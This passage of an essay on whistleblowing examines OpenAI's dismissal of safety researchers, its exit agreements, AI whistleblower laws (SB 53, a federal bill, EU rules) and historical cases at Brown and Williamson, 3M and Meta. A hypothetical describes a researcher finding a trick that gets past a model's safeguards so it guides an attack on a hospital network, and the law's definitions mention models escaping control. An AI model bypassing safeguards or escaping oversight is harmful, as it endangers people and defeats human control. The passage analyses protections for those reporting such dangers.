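| Later explanations | Stay the same and become more specific | Change when challenged | Stayed the same but remained vague |

It would be most useful to know what happened to the colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI questioned eight people who had all used Signal in the same way, and that four of them had criticised the company. If OpenAI had then dismissed three of the eight at random, the chance that all three would be critics is 4 in 56, or about 7 per cent. That result would be suspicious but not conclusive. If instead the other five had never used disappearing messages, the same three dismissals would look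 much more like OpenAI enforcing a rule.

The timing gives OpenAI some support. It had put up with open criticism from these people for months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Korbak had even posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. In September, though, a secret appeared in the press. The company was already nervous about spies, if The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* is right that a man had been arrested a few weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging its meeting rooms. But OpenAI's published statements don't accuse the three of being The Information's source, although that was the leak the company had set out to trace.

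Balesni himself has suggested an explanation other than retaliation or fair discipline. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a post in which he wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". The public evidence fits this at least as well as it fits a plot to silence critics. OpenAI was probably looking for a real leak and came to distrust people whose work and opinions had put them in touch with the man it suspected. Mowshowitz finds that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, mainly because of OpenAI's record. That record is a fair reason for suspicion, but much of it consists of earlier cases in which nobody proved the motive either.

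The effect on colleagues may be much the same whatever the motive was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is hardly neutral, and nobody has surveyed them, but the fear would be reasonable. If OpenAI had dismissed someone for sending a particular file to a particular person, other staff would know not to do that. Because they don't know what the offence was, cautious employees will avoid everything that might resemble it, including work the company wants them to do, and auditors who depend on frank answers from staff will learn less.

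The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened so far. Inc. Russia lists METR among four groups in a pilot programme that OpenAI announced in November. The programme gives outside researchers access to experimental models and internal systems, though OpenAI can withhold some material. The company was under heavy public pressure by then, so the programme is weak evidence of why it dismissed the three.

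### Does the pattern carry over?

Of the three ways to remove an objection, denying a team resources is the best documented at AI developers. Leike told OpenAI's leaders that his team lacked the computing power to do its work, and he resigned when nothing changed. Unnamed colleagues confirmed the shortage. The evidence of intent is weaker, since OpenAI may simply have preferred to use its computing power on products. But whether managers disliked the research or just ranked it last makes little difference to the researchers or to anyone relying on their results.

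The conditions for dismissing objectors clearly exist at AI developers, which have staff who object, secrets that are easy to mishandle, and wide freedom to dismiss people. But no public AI case yet has evidence of dismissal for an objection as strong as the evidence the commission's hearings produced about Thiokol's reassignments. No known reassignment at an AI developer can be tied to an objection, so the industrial cases offer only a forecast for that method.

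AI researchers have a large advantage over Boisjoly because other employers want them. Leike joined Anthropic about two weeks after resigning and led similar work there. Sutskever founded his own company within about a month. METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of being the leaker. Boisjoly had spent his career in the rocket industry, which had few employers, all dependent on the same government customers. A researcher who expects to find work within weeks has less to fear from speaking up, so a manager who knows this has less reason to try to frighten her.

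The job market does not protect all safety staff equally. Dismissal for mishandling secrets casts doubt on a person's discretion, the quality a rival most wants in safety staff because they see its unreleased models. In the United States, employees on the common H-1B visa usually have only 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor. Policy and programme staff may also find it harder to get good offers than well-known researchers do.

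Easy rehiring can even help a company get rid of dissent. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when people can easily leave an organisation, those who care most about its faults may go first, leaving fewer people to complain. If the most worried researchers at several companies move to the one they consider most careful, that company may gain good safety staff, but the others will have fewer people who object.

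A new job also doesn't restore access to the former employer's work. McDonald could repair the booster joint because he had stayed at Thiokol, which had the drawings, the test equipment and the other engineers. Leike could continue his research at Anthropic, but he could no longer test OpenAI's unreleased models or see how much computing power it used to make them safe.

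## Confidentiality agreements and the law on whistleblowing

A researcher who leaves an AI developer still knows what her tests of its models showed. Whether she can tell anyone depends on what she signed, how much money she would put at risk, and whether a law protects the report she wants to make. A colleague who stays faces the same constraints and could also lose her job.

### What each restriction forbids

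A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids revealing a company's confidential information. Most people sign one when they join a technology company, and it usually still binds them after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism relies only on public information. Companies tend to offer departing employees money to sign one. A trade-secret claim needs no contract. If information is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, the owner can sue anyone who improperly takes or reveals it.

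Suppose a former tester gives an interview about a model that her old employer hasn't released. If she says that the model broke into a simulated power grid in three of ten attempts, she breaches her nondisclosure agreement. If she calls the company reckless and cites only its published reports, she reveals nothing confidential, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid the criticism. If she hands over the company's training code, the company can sue her for taking a trade secret, even if she never signed an agreement.

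US law makes some exceptions. A 2016 federal law lets people share trade secrets in confidence with a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Judges may also refuse to enforce a contract that would conceal a crime. Neither exception clearly helps someone whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal.

### Severance, health cover and shares

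To enforce an NDA in court, a company has to find a breach, sue, and persuade a judge. It can much more easily withhold something it owes the person who signed. That person then has to sue, probably without a salary. The company may withhold severance, or health insurance, which most working-age Americans get through an employer. At AI developers, it is often vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned by staying long enough.

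Threatening to take away an employee's vested equity can get her to sign a confidentiality agreement even if the agreement is probably void. Suppose an engineer has $1.7 million in vested equity and believes a court would side with her four times out of five. If she refuses to sign, she has a one in five chance of losing the equity, an expected loss of $340,000 before legal fees. Most people would sign, because they would give up only the freedom to say things they may never want to say.

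### Jeffrey Wigand and CBS

Brown and Williamson hired Wigand, a biochemist, at the end of 1988, and he hoped to develop a safer cigarette. He fell out with Thomas Sandefur, who became chief executive, over several matters. One was coumarin, a pipe tobacco flavouring that had caused tumours in laboratory animals. Wigand wanted it removed at once, but by his account managers refused because sales would suffer. The company dismissed him in March 1993 with a severance package that included health insurance, which he badly needed because one of his daughters had a serious medical condition.

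Later that year Brown and Williamson accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement by discussing his severance terms with a colleague. It suspended his severance pay, and his family's health cover was also at risk. To keep both, he signed a stricter agreement that bound him for life. The company obtained this agreement without having to prove to a judge that he had revealed anything important.

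In 1994 Lowell Bergman, a producer at the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, hired Wigand as a consultant to explain another tobacco company's documents. In August 1995 Wigand recorded an interview about his former employer, Brown and Williamson, but CBS's lawyers objected to broadcasting it. Wigand had promised the company that he would stay silent, and someone who knowingly persuades another person to break a contract can be liable for the resulting losses. CBS had paid him for the earlier work and agreed to cover him if anyone sued him for libel, so a jury might have thought CBS had induced him to talk.

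CBS could have defended a libel suit by proving that Wigand was telling the truth. That might not have helped in a suit for inducing him to break his confidentiality agreement, since the agreement forbade him to reveal true information. On 12 November 1995 *60 Minutes* broadcast a report without the interview, although Brown and Williamson had not sued CBS and many media lawyers doubted that it could have won. The network had other reasons for caution. A huge lawsuit could have upset its sale to Westinghouse, and its chairman's son ran Lorillard, another tobacco company.

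The press soon identified Wigand. Brown and Williamson sued him in Kentucky, where he lived, and a judge there temporarily ordered him not to talk. But Mississippi was suing the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and its lawyers wanted him as a witness. He testified there on 29 November, although he risked jail for contempt when he went home. He said that Sandefur had misled Congress about addiction, that the company used ammonia compounds to strengthen the effect of nicotine, and that its lawyers had edited scientific records.

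The court sealed Jeffrey Wigand's deposition, but the *Wall Street Journal* obtained the transcript and published it in January 1996. CBS broadcast its interview with him on 4 February, almost three years after Brown and Williamson dismissed him. By then, much less of his account was still secret. The company dropped its case against him as part of the tobacco industry's 1997 settlement with the states.

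Wigand's confidentiality agreement delayed CBS's broadcast of his interview for months, even though CBS had never signed it, but it couldn't keep him from testifying in Mississippi. Such an agreement usually doesn't excuse a witness from answering questions in a lawsuit. Former employees can testify this way only if someone is already suing the company and knows which of them to call as witnesses. California's suit against OpenAI might give the company's former staff that opportunity.

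### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to agree to a similar silence. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, describes the terms. Former employees could never criticise the company, do anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. OpenAI seems to have had such terms since 2017, but the public didn't learn of them for years, largely because the people who had signed weren't allowed to talk about them.

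Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting and governance. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. On 11 May he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that he had given up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later and wasn't sure yet what he would say.

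Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox on 17 May. She later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman apologised and promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it had never done so and never would, whether or not they had signed. It dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the old ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, but only five have said publicly that the company released them.

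Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to take back equity, but Vox reported that he and other OpenAI leaders had signed documents containing it. A signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but departing employees had to take it seriously either way. If OpenAI is right that it never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat worked without being carried out.

This pattern carries over from tobacco to AI more clearly than schedule pressure or dismissal does. In both industries, contracts restricted what employees could say, and the evidence includes OpenAI's own contracts rather than competing accounts of someone's motive. OpenAI gave way a week after Kokotajlo's comment, whereas Wigand waited years. Tobacco contracts hid research on nicotine, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's agreements hid a specific danger.

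After OpenAI's reversal, Kokotajlo pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. He could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he could not freely describe the internal evidence behind that view. For a tester with a worrying result, this restriction matters more than the one OpenAI lifted.

Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in June 2024, and a co-founder said that people who had signed such terms were free to say that they had. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on whether they state that their agreements can't block whistleblowing about safety. AIWI reports that in the institute's January 2026 AI Safety Index, only Anthropic got full marks, OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed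 no such protection. The grades are based on what companies publish, so they don't measure how a company would treat an actual whistleblower.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risks, set up anonymous ways to report risks, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks. Six people signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind and still leads a team there.

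The last request went furthest, because it would have let staff share confidential information publicly when other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. It didn't accept that staff may go public if those fail.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, that the company's NDAs illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. The complaint had a sound legal basis, because an SEC rule bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 the SEC used that rule to fine a privately held company $225,000 over severance terms that made employees give up whistleblower rewards. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that summer. The SEC has announced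 no action on the complaint.

Even a successful complaint would have had limited effect. The SEC can stop a company from discouraging reports of securities violations, but releasing a model that helps someone attack a hospital doesn't violate securities law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* makes a similar point about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which may protect employees of listed AI companies if their reports involve shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. A researcher could use the Act if her company had lied to investors about a test, but probably not if it had told them the truth and released the model anyway.

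### Dangerous but legal

Most American whistleblower law protects private-sector employees who report illegal acts. California's general statute, which covers most staff of the leading developers, protects reports of legal violations in any industry. But many of the risks that AI safety staff worry about involve no illegal act. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) compares this gap in the law to the case of Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, other services with slightly different technology had replaced it.

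Congress has protected workers who report danger in some other industries. Federal law covers railway workers who report hazardous conditions and federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Since the Challenger disaster, Congress has given similar protection to the staff of NASA's contractors. Federal law would therefore protect an engineer in Boisjoly's position today if he reported a dangerous but legal launch to the government, but it might not protect an AI researcher who reported a dangerous but legal release.

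Unlike most states, New York protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger. California added a narrower protection for AI staff in 2025, and Congress is considering a wider one. The EU has extended its general whistleblower rules to AI.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer may not use a contract to block reports that the law protects, so an NDA is no defence to a retaliation claim.

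"Covered employees" may report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

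The law also makes a large developer's safety promises enforceable. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and not make misleading statements about its compliance. Under California's general statute, any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken these rules can report it. If managers skip a test promised in the framework to meet a launch date, an employee can therefore report them rather than only object internally. But the company can revise the framework and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it might relax a rule, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

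A covered employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to the penalty. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty without the report. This helps the employee because she would usually have to prove a motive that only the employer knows. The rule would help in a case like OpenAI's October dismissals only if the employee had made a protected report, and talking to an outside safety group doesn't count.

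Late amendments weakened the bill. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a list of changes from the California Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that the changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

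The law does protect some warnings about legal conduct that had no protection in California before, so "illusion" is too strong. But it excludes contractors, which is a serious gap. Developers often hire them to attack models before release to find weaknesses, so they may be the first to discover a danger. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, also finds it unclear which employees count as "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the relevant risks. The phrase could cover most security staff or only a small safety team. An employee would have to guess whether the law covers her before speaking up, and a court might later rule that it does not.

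LawAI also notes that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Damages and legal fees in a private lawsuit would matter more, but the employee has to bring the suit.

Congress could override parts of SB 53. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package would move frontier safety rules from the states to the federal government. The package's sponsor hoped for a floor vote in December 2026. An earlier draft had its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on staff would depend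 on the final wording.

### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors across the country. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. People could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company, and no contract could waive their rights. A person who won a retaliation case would get her job back and twice her lost pay.

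Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul had blocked another AI bill in this way earlier that month, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

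Grassley's attempt failed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) listed the bill as still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employer could point to any response, however weak, and argue that the employee had nothing to report. The risk is real, but the bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* the response was inadequate, so the employee wouldn't have to prove it was. Deleting the phrase would still be better, because it would leave "substantial and specific danger", which judges know how to interpret from decades of cases about federal employees.

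The bill also doesn't clearly cover staff of independent evaluation groups, who often work with a developer through a partnership rather than a paid contract. It has no provision on whether a dismissed employee can recover unvested equity. Someone who earns $300,000 a year and spends a year out of work would get $600,000 in double back pay, but could lose several million dollars in shares that were due to vest. That risk could keep an employee quiet even after the bill passed.

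### The EU rules

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would matter in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. An employer that penalises someone after a protected report must show it had another good reason.

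In principle, the directive still requires a breach. But under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including large-scale harm to public safety. A release that is dangerous but legal in California may therefore be a breach in Europe if the developer hasn't done enough to reduce the danger. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that a breach has happened or is very likely to happen.

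The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, which SB 53 and the federal bill don't. Someone may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there are reasonable grounds to think the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. The main difficulty is geographic, because each member state applies the directive through its own law. A researcher with a Californian contract could send a report to Brussels but might not be able to use European law to get her job back.

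| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in November 2026 | Cover the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who | Staff responsible for certain risks; all employees for breaches of law | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants and some relatives |
| What | Catastrophic danger; breaches of law | Poor response to a specific danger; security lapses; breaches of federal law | Breaches of the AI Act and certain other EU laws |
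| To whom | State attorney general, federal authority, managers | Regulators, Attorney General, Congress, managers | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases |
| Remedy | Court orders, damages, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Interim relief and compensation under national law |

### One week before release

Suppose that a week before a new model's release, a safety researcher at a large developer in San Francisco finds a simple trick that gets past the model's safeguards. The model then guides an amateur through an attack on a hospital network. Her managers read her report, add a filter that she thinks people will easily evade, and keep the release date. They follow the company's published framework and say nothing false.

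SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her, because a person directs the attack and the law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that this exclusion applies however large the attack is. On a strict reading, the law wouldn't protect her even if she told only her own manager. If she had instead found a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, she could report it to the state attorney general, as long as she reasonably believed that it created a specific and substantial danger on the scale the law requires.

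Even then, the model could be public before she got her first update, because the company has to update an anonymous reporter only once a month. It has to share reports with its directors only once a quarter. The attorney general could read her report at once but has no clear power to act if the company hasn't broken the law. A judge could quickly order the company to stop retaliating against her, but this would not delay the release.

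The federal bill would fit her case better. A hospital attack is a specific danger, it doesn't matter who directs it, and she could call a member of Congress that afternoon. The company would say the filter was an appropriate response, and she would need good reasons to think it wasn't. If the company dismissed her, she would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't made a final decision after 180 days, she could go to court, about 25 weeks after the release.

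If she worked in Dublin instead, she could tell the European Commission's AI Office that the company was about to breach its duty to reduce systemic risk. The office can demand information and, if necessary, restrict the model in the EU, but it is unlikely to act within a week. National authorities have up to seven days just to acknowledge such reports. Her strongest option would be to go to the press and argue that the danger was imminent, but she would be relying on a national court to agree with her later.

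All three would protect the researcher better than they would protect hospital patients. Whistleblower law normally limits what an employer can do to someone who reports a danger, and leaves others to act on the report. AI's short release cycle makes this limitation more serious. In the tobacco cases, evidence that came out years late was still useful because people were still smoking the same products.

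### What companies have good reason to keep secret

AI developers have stronger reasons for secrecy than a cigarette company that wanted to hide the effects of nicotine. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it and remove its safeguards. Rivals who learn how a company trained its model can save years of work. Safety findings can be dangerous to publish, since a full account of how a tester got a model's help with a pathogen would help someone else do the same. Companies are also more likely to let outside assessors see unreleased models if they trust the assessors not to publish what they find.

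These reasons justify blocking some disclosures completely. An employee can warn the public without publishing weights, training code or a working method for getting past safeguards. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to competitors.

A confidential report to a regulator is different because the regulator may need the full method to check whether the danger is real, and the law can limit who else sees it. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and directs officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. Government offices do leak, and hackers break into them, but that risk is a poor reason to keep the danger from the one office that might act on it.

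Fear of theft is a reason to protect some whistleblowers, because an employee who reports that the weights are badly guarded helps to keep them secret. The federal bill protects such reports for this reason.

A company's need for secrecy can't justify banning criticism based on public facts. A company may reasonably settle an occasional personal dispute with a promise that neither side will attack the other, but that doesn't justify making every departing researcher choose between keeping her shares and being free to criticize the company.

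The hardest case is a public warning that gives only the conclusion, such as "this model can help an amateur attack a hospital, and the company plans to release it on Monday". The warning contains almost nothing a thief could use, but rivals can learn from it what is possible, and criminals can learn which model to try. The company's security argument for silence is weaker before release, because few outsiders can use the model and the warning does little to help an attacker. After release, the same warning could send people looking for the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

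The researcher could also be wrong, and the company would find it hard to correct her without revealing more secrets. The EU's approach is a reasonable compromise, since it usually expects her to report to the authorities first and lets her go public if they don't act or the danger is urgent. An American AI researcher who went public in the same circumstances would still have to rely on her former employer not to sue.

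## Harms that are hard to observe

A researcher who is free to speak still has to convince people, which is much easier if she can point to someone the product has already hurt. Company scientists have often had no such victim to point to when they objected. Their managers could then make the reasonable, and convenient, request for better evidence.

### Delay, attribution and control of the data

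A harm may appear long after its cause, so nobody is ill yet when the company decides to sell the product. It may be hard to attribute, because people also become ill or unhappy for other reasons. Or the company may control the data needed to measure it, such as test results or records of what customers do. A company can't do much about delay or attribution, but it decides whether to collect data and who sees it.

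| Case | Delay | Attribution | Control of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 73 seconds | Easy, from film and wreckage | NASA and Thiokol, until the commission asked |
| Tobacco | Decades for most lung cancers | Possible, because smoking multiplies the risk many times | Companies held their nicotine research, but anyone could count smokers |
| PFOS | Years to decades | Very hard, with many possible diseases and hardly anyone unexposed | Mostly 3M |
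| Facebook and Instagram | Days to years | Hard, because teenagers are unhappy for many reasons | Mostly Meta |

The Challenger disaster was the easiest of these harms to observe, which is partly why it became the standard example. Tobacco shows that a long delay alone doesn't make a harm hard to observe. Smoking makes lung cancer roughly 15 to 30 times as likely, so doctors outside the industry could show the link in the 1950s by asking people whether they smoked. The harm from PFOS was hard to observe in all three ways.

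### Kris Hansen's blood samples

In 1997 Jim Johnson, a senior scientist at 3M, asked Kris Hansen, a chemist who had worked there for about a year, to check a strange result. An outside laboratory measuring PFOS in the blood of 3M's factory workers had tested American Red Cross blood for comparison. That blood should have been clean, but the laboratory kept finding a contaminant in it. Hansen identified the contaminant as PFOS, according to ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024).

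Hansen's managers suspected a mistake. She cleaned her mass spectrometer (a machine that identifies molecules by weighing them), then the whole laboratory, and tested her syringes, bags and tubes. 3M bought three more of the machines and sent her to repeat the work at the manufacturer. A company epidemiologist gave her a blood sample and, after she reported PFOS in it, told her it came from his horse. She wondered how the chemical had reached the horse. She later found that laboratory rats that ate more fish meal had more PFOS in their blood, which suggested that it was spreading through the food chain.

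She needed blood without PFOS to prove that her equipment wasn't adding it. Some samples collected in rural China in the 1980s and 1990s showed no trace of it, and neither did blood collected before 3M made the chemical. This settled where the PFOS came from, but old blood samples were little help in finding out whether it made people ill. To measure an effect on health, researchers would have to compare people with PFOS in their blood to people without it, and almost everyone had it.

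Any one of her managers' questions would have been fair, since samples are easily contaminated when testing for tiny traces, but 3M had already answered them. In 1998 Richard Newmark, another 3M scientist, told Hansen that he had confirmed PFOS in human blood in the 1970s and that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit it. Johnson told ProPublica decades later that he too had found it in blood from the general public. He had not mentioned this when he gave Hansen the job. 3M had also found in the late 1970s that a daily dose of 4.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight could kill a monkey within weeks. That dose was far higher than people's exposure, but an internal report in 1979 called the chemical "certainly more toxic than anticipated" and recommended longer studies.

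Early in 1999, Hansen presented her results to the chief executive, Livio DeSimone. She recalls that the executives wanted to know who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed, and that DeSimone seemed to fall asleep. Her boss, Dale Bacon, then told her to do only the experiments a supervisor requested, to share the data only with that person, and not to ask what the results meant. Bacon later said he didn't remember the specifics of her account, and 3M did not answer most of ProPublica's questions about it.

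Hansen believed for about 20 years that PFOS was harmless. She specialised in detecting chemicals rather than their health effects, and 3M's medical staff said that factory workers with much higher levels were healthy. In Minnesota Public Radio's *Toxic Traces* (2005), the medical director, Larry Zobel, put the workers' levels at 60 to 1,000 times those of the general population. But the workers' health didn't show that PFOS was harmless. People who hold factory jobs tend to be healthier than average, 3M's studies focused on male workers rather than pregnant women or children, and a few hundred workers were too few to reveal a small rise in a rare disease.

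### Rich Purdy's letter and the phase-out

Rich Purdy, who worked on the effects of PFOS on wildlife, emailed his resignation to five people at 3M and two addresses at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 28 March 1999. Purdy (1999), in *Rich Purdy's resignation*, called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB", a family of industrial chemicals that the United States had banned in the 1970s. He had spent nine months asking for a sample to test before he got one, although the division apparently had it all along. 3M had told the EPA about PFOS in the blood of animals, but not that some of them were eaglets too young to have eaten anything except fish from remote lakes, which meant that the pollution had travelled a long way.

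His claim that his assessment showed a "greater than 100% probability" of harm to sea mammals was easy to attack, because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. He had probably divided the animals' estimated exposure by a dose known to cause harm, and called any result above one a probability above 100 per cent. A company committee asked for a better measurement of PFOS in fish meal before it reconsidered his assessment. The request was sensible, but three months later nobody had made the measurement.

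Purdy also complained that 3M had told staff on the project not to write down their thoughts, in case a court later ordered the company to hand over the notes. For a harm that takes decades to appear, such notes may be the only evidence of what a company knew. Zobel replied in 2005 that 3M had always meant to report everything but wanted final, validated data first.

Purdy's managers persuaded him to stay, and he left for good in February 2000. On 16 May 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. That day Charles Auer, an EPA official who had been on Purdy's list of recipients, explained the decision to foreign governments in an email, *Phaseout of PFOS* (Auer, 2000). He reported that many rats whose parents and grandparents had received the chemical died soon after birth, and that the human body takes about four years to get rid of half its PFOS. He also admitted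 to "considerable uncertainty" in the agency's estimates of risk to people. The email doesn't mention Purdy or Hansen, so it is hard to say how much either influenced the EPA, though the agency was relying on the kind of data they had gathered.

Auer's email cited no one whom PFOS had made ill, although ProPublica reports that 3M executives knew by 1979 of liver abnormalities in factory workers. The EPA supported the phase-out because the chemical didn't break down, built up in the body, and killed young rats. 3M argued that the rats might have died from a mechanism found only in animals that bear litters. Auer still called continued production "an unacceptable technology", but conceded that forcing 3M to stop would have been difficult and slow.

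Proof of illness is still hard to get. If a firefighter stops using foam that contains PFOS, the level in his body will fall to about an eighth in 12 years, so a doctor who tests him when he develops cancer may find little. 3M paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2006 over late reports to the EPA. Minnesota sued the company in 2010 and settled for $850 million on 20 February 2018, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *3M LAWSUIT*. 3M admitted no fault in that case. Its 2023 settlement with water suppliers could reach $12.5 billion, depending on how many of them need to remove the chemicals. 3M stopped making the whole family of chemicals at the end of 2025, but it still expects to use other companies' versions in some products, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026).

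### Surveys and experiments at Meta

Arturo Béjar led safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and came back as a consultant in 2019. The company mainly measured harm by prevalence, the share of views that went to posts breaking its rules. Béjar thought this missed most of what upset people, so his team asked users directly. In a 2021 survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users, 13 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the past week, and about 8 per cent of all respondents said someone had bullied them.

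At about that time, Meta reported that bullying and harassment made up roughly 0.05 per cent of views on Instagram. Both figures can be right. At that rate, someone who looks at 2,000 posts a week would see one such post a week on average. This measure, called prevalence, makes a harm look rare because it counts views rather than people. It also misses private messages and cruel remarks that break no rule.

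On 5 October 2021, the day Frances Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed his findings to Zuckerberg and other executives. Two years later, he told a Senate subcommittee that Zuckerberg never replied. Meta responded that surveys of users' perceptions are only one part of its safety work and that the surveys had led to new features, such as warnings to people about to post a hurtful comment.

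A year before Béjar's email, Meta worked with the research firm Nielsen on an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to a court filing that became public in November 2025. Meta ended the project. The filing quotes an employee who compared keeping such results quiet to what tobacco companies had done. Meta said the study was flawed because people who expected to feel better without Facebook did feel better.

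That is a weakness, since nobody can give up Facebook without noticing. But it was a reason to design a better study, and outsiders had already run one. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being among some 2,700 participants. So Meta didn't control all the evidence about how Facebook affects mood, though it had much more control over evidence about rare harms and what happens in private messages.

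The allegations about virtual reality go further, because they concern data that Meta may have chosen not to collect or keep. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had discouraged research into harm to children who used its headsets. Sattizahn said that a teenager interviewed in Germany had described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in virtual reality, and that a manager ordered the team to delete the recording and notes. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law might require it to delete data about children under 13 that it had collected without a parent's consent. Outsiders can't check either side's account against the recording, because it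 no longer exists.

### The verdicts of 2026

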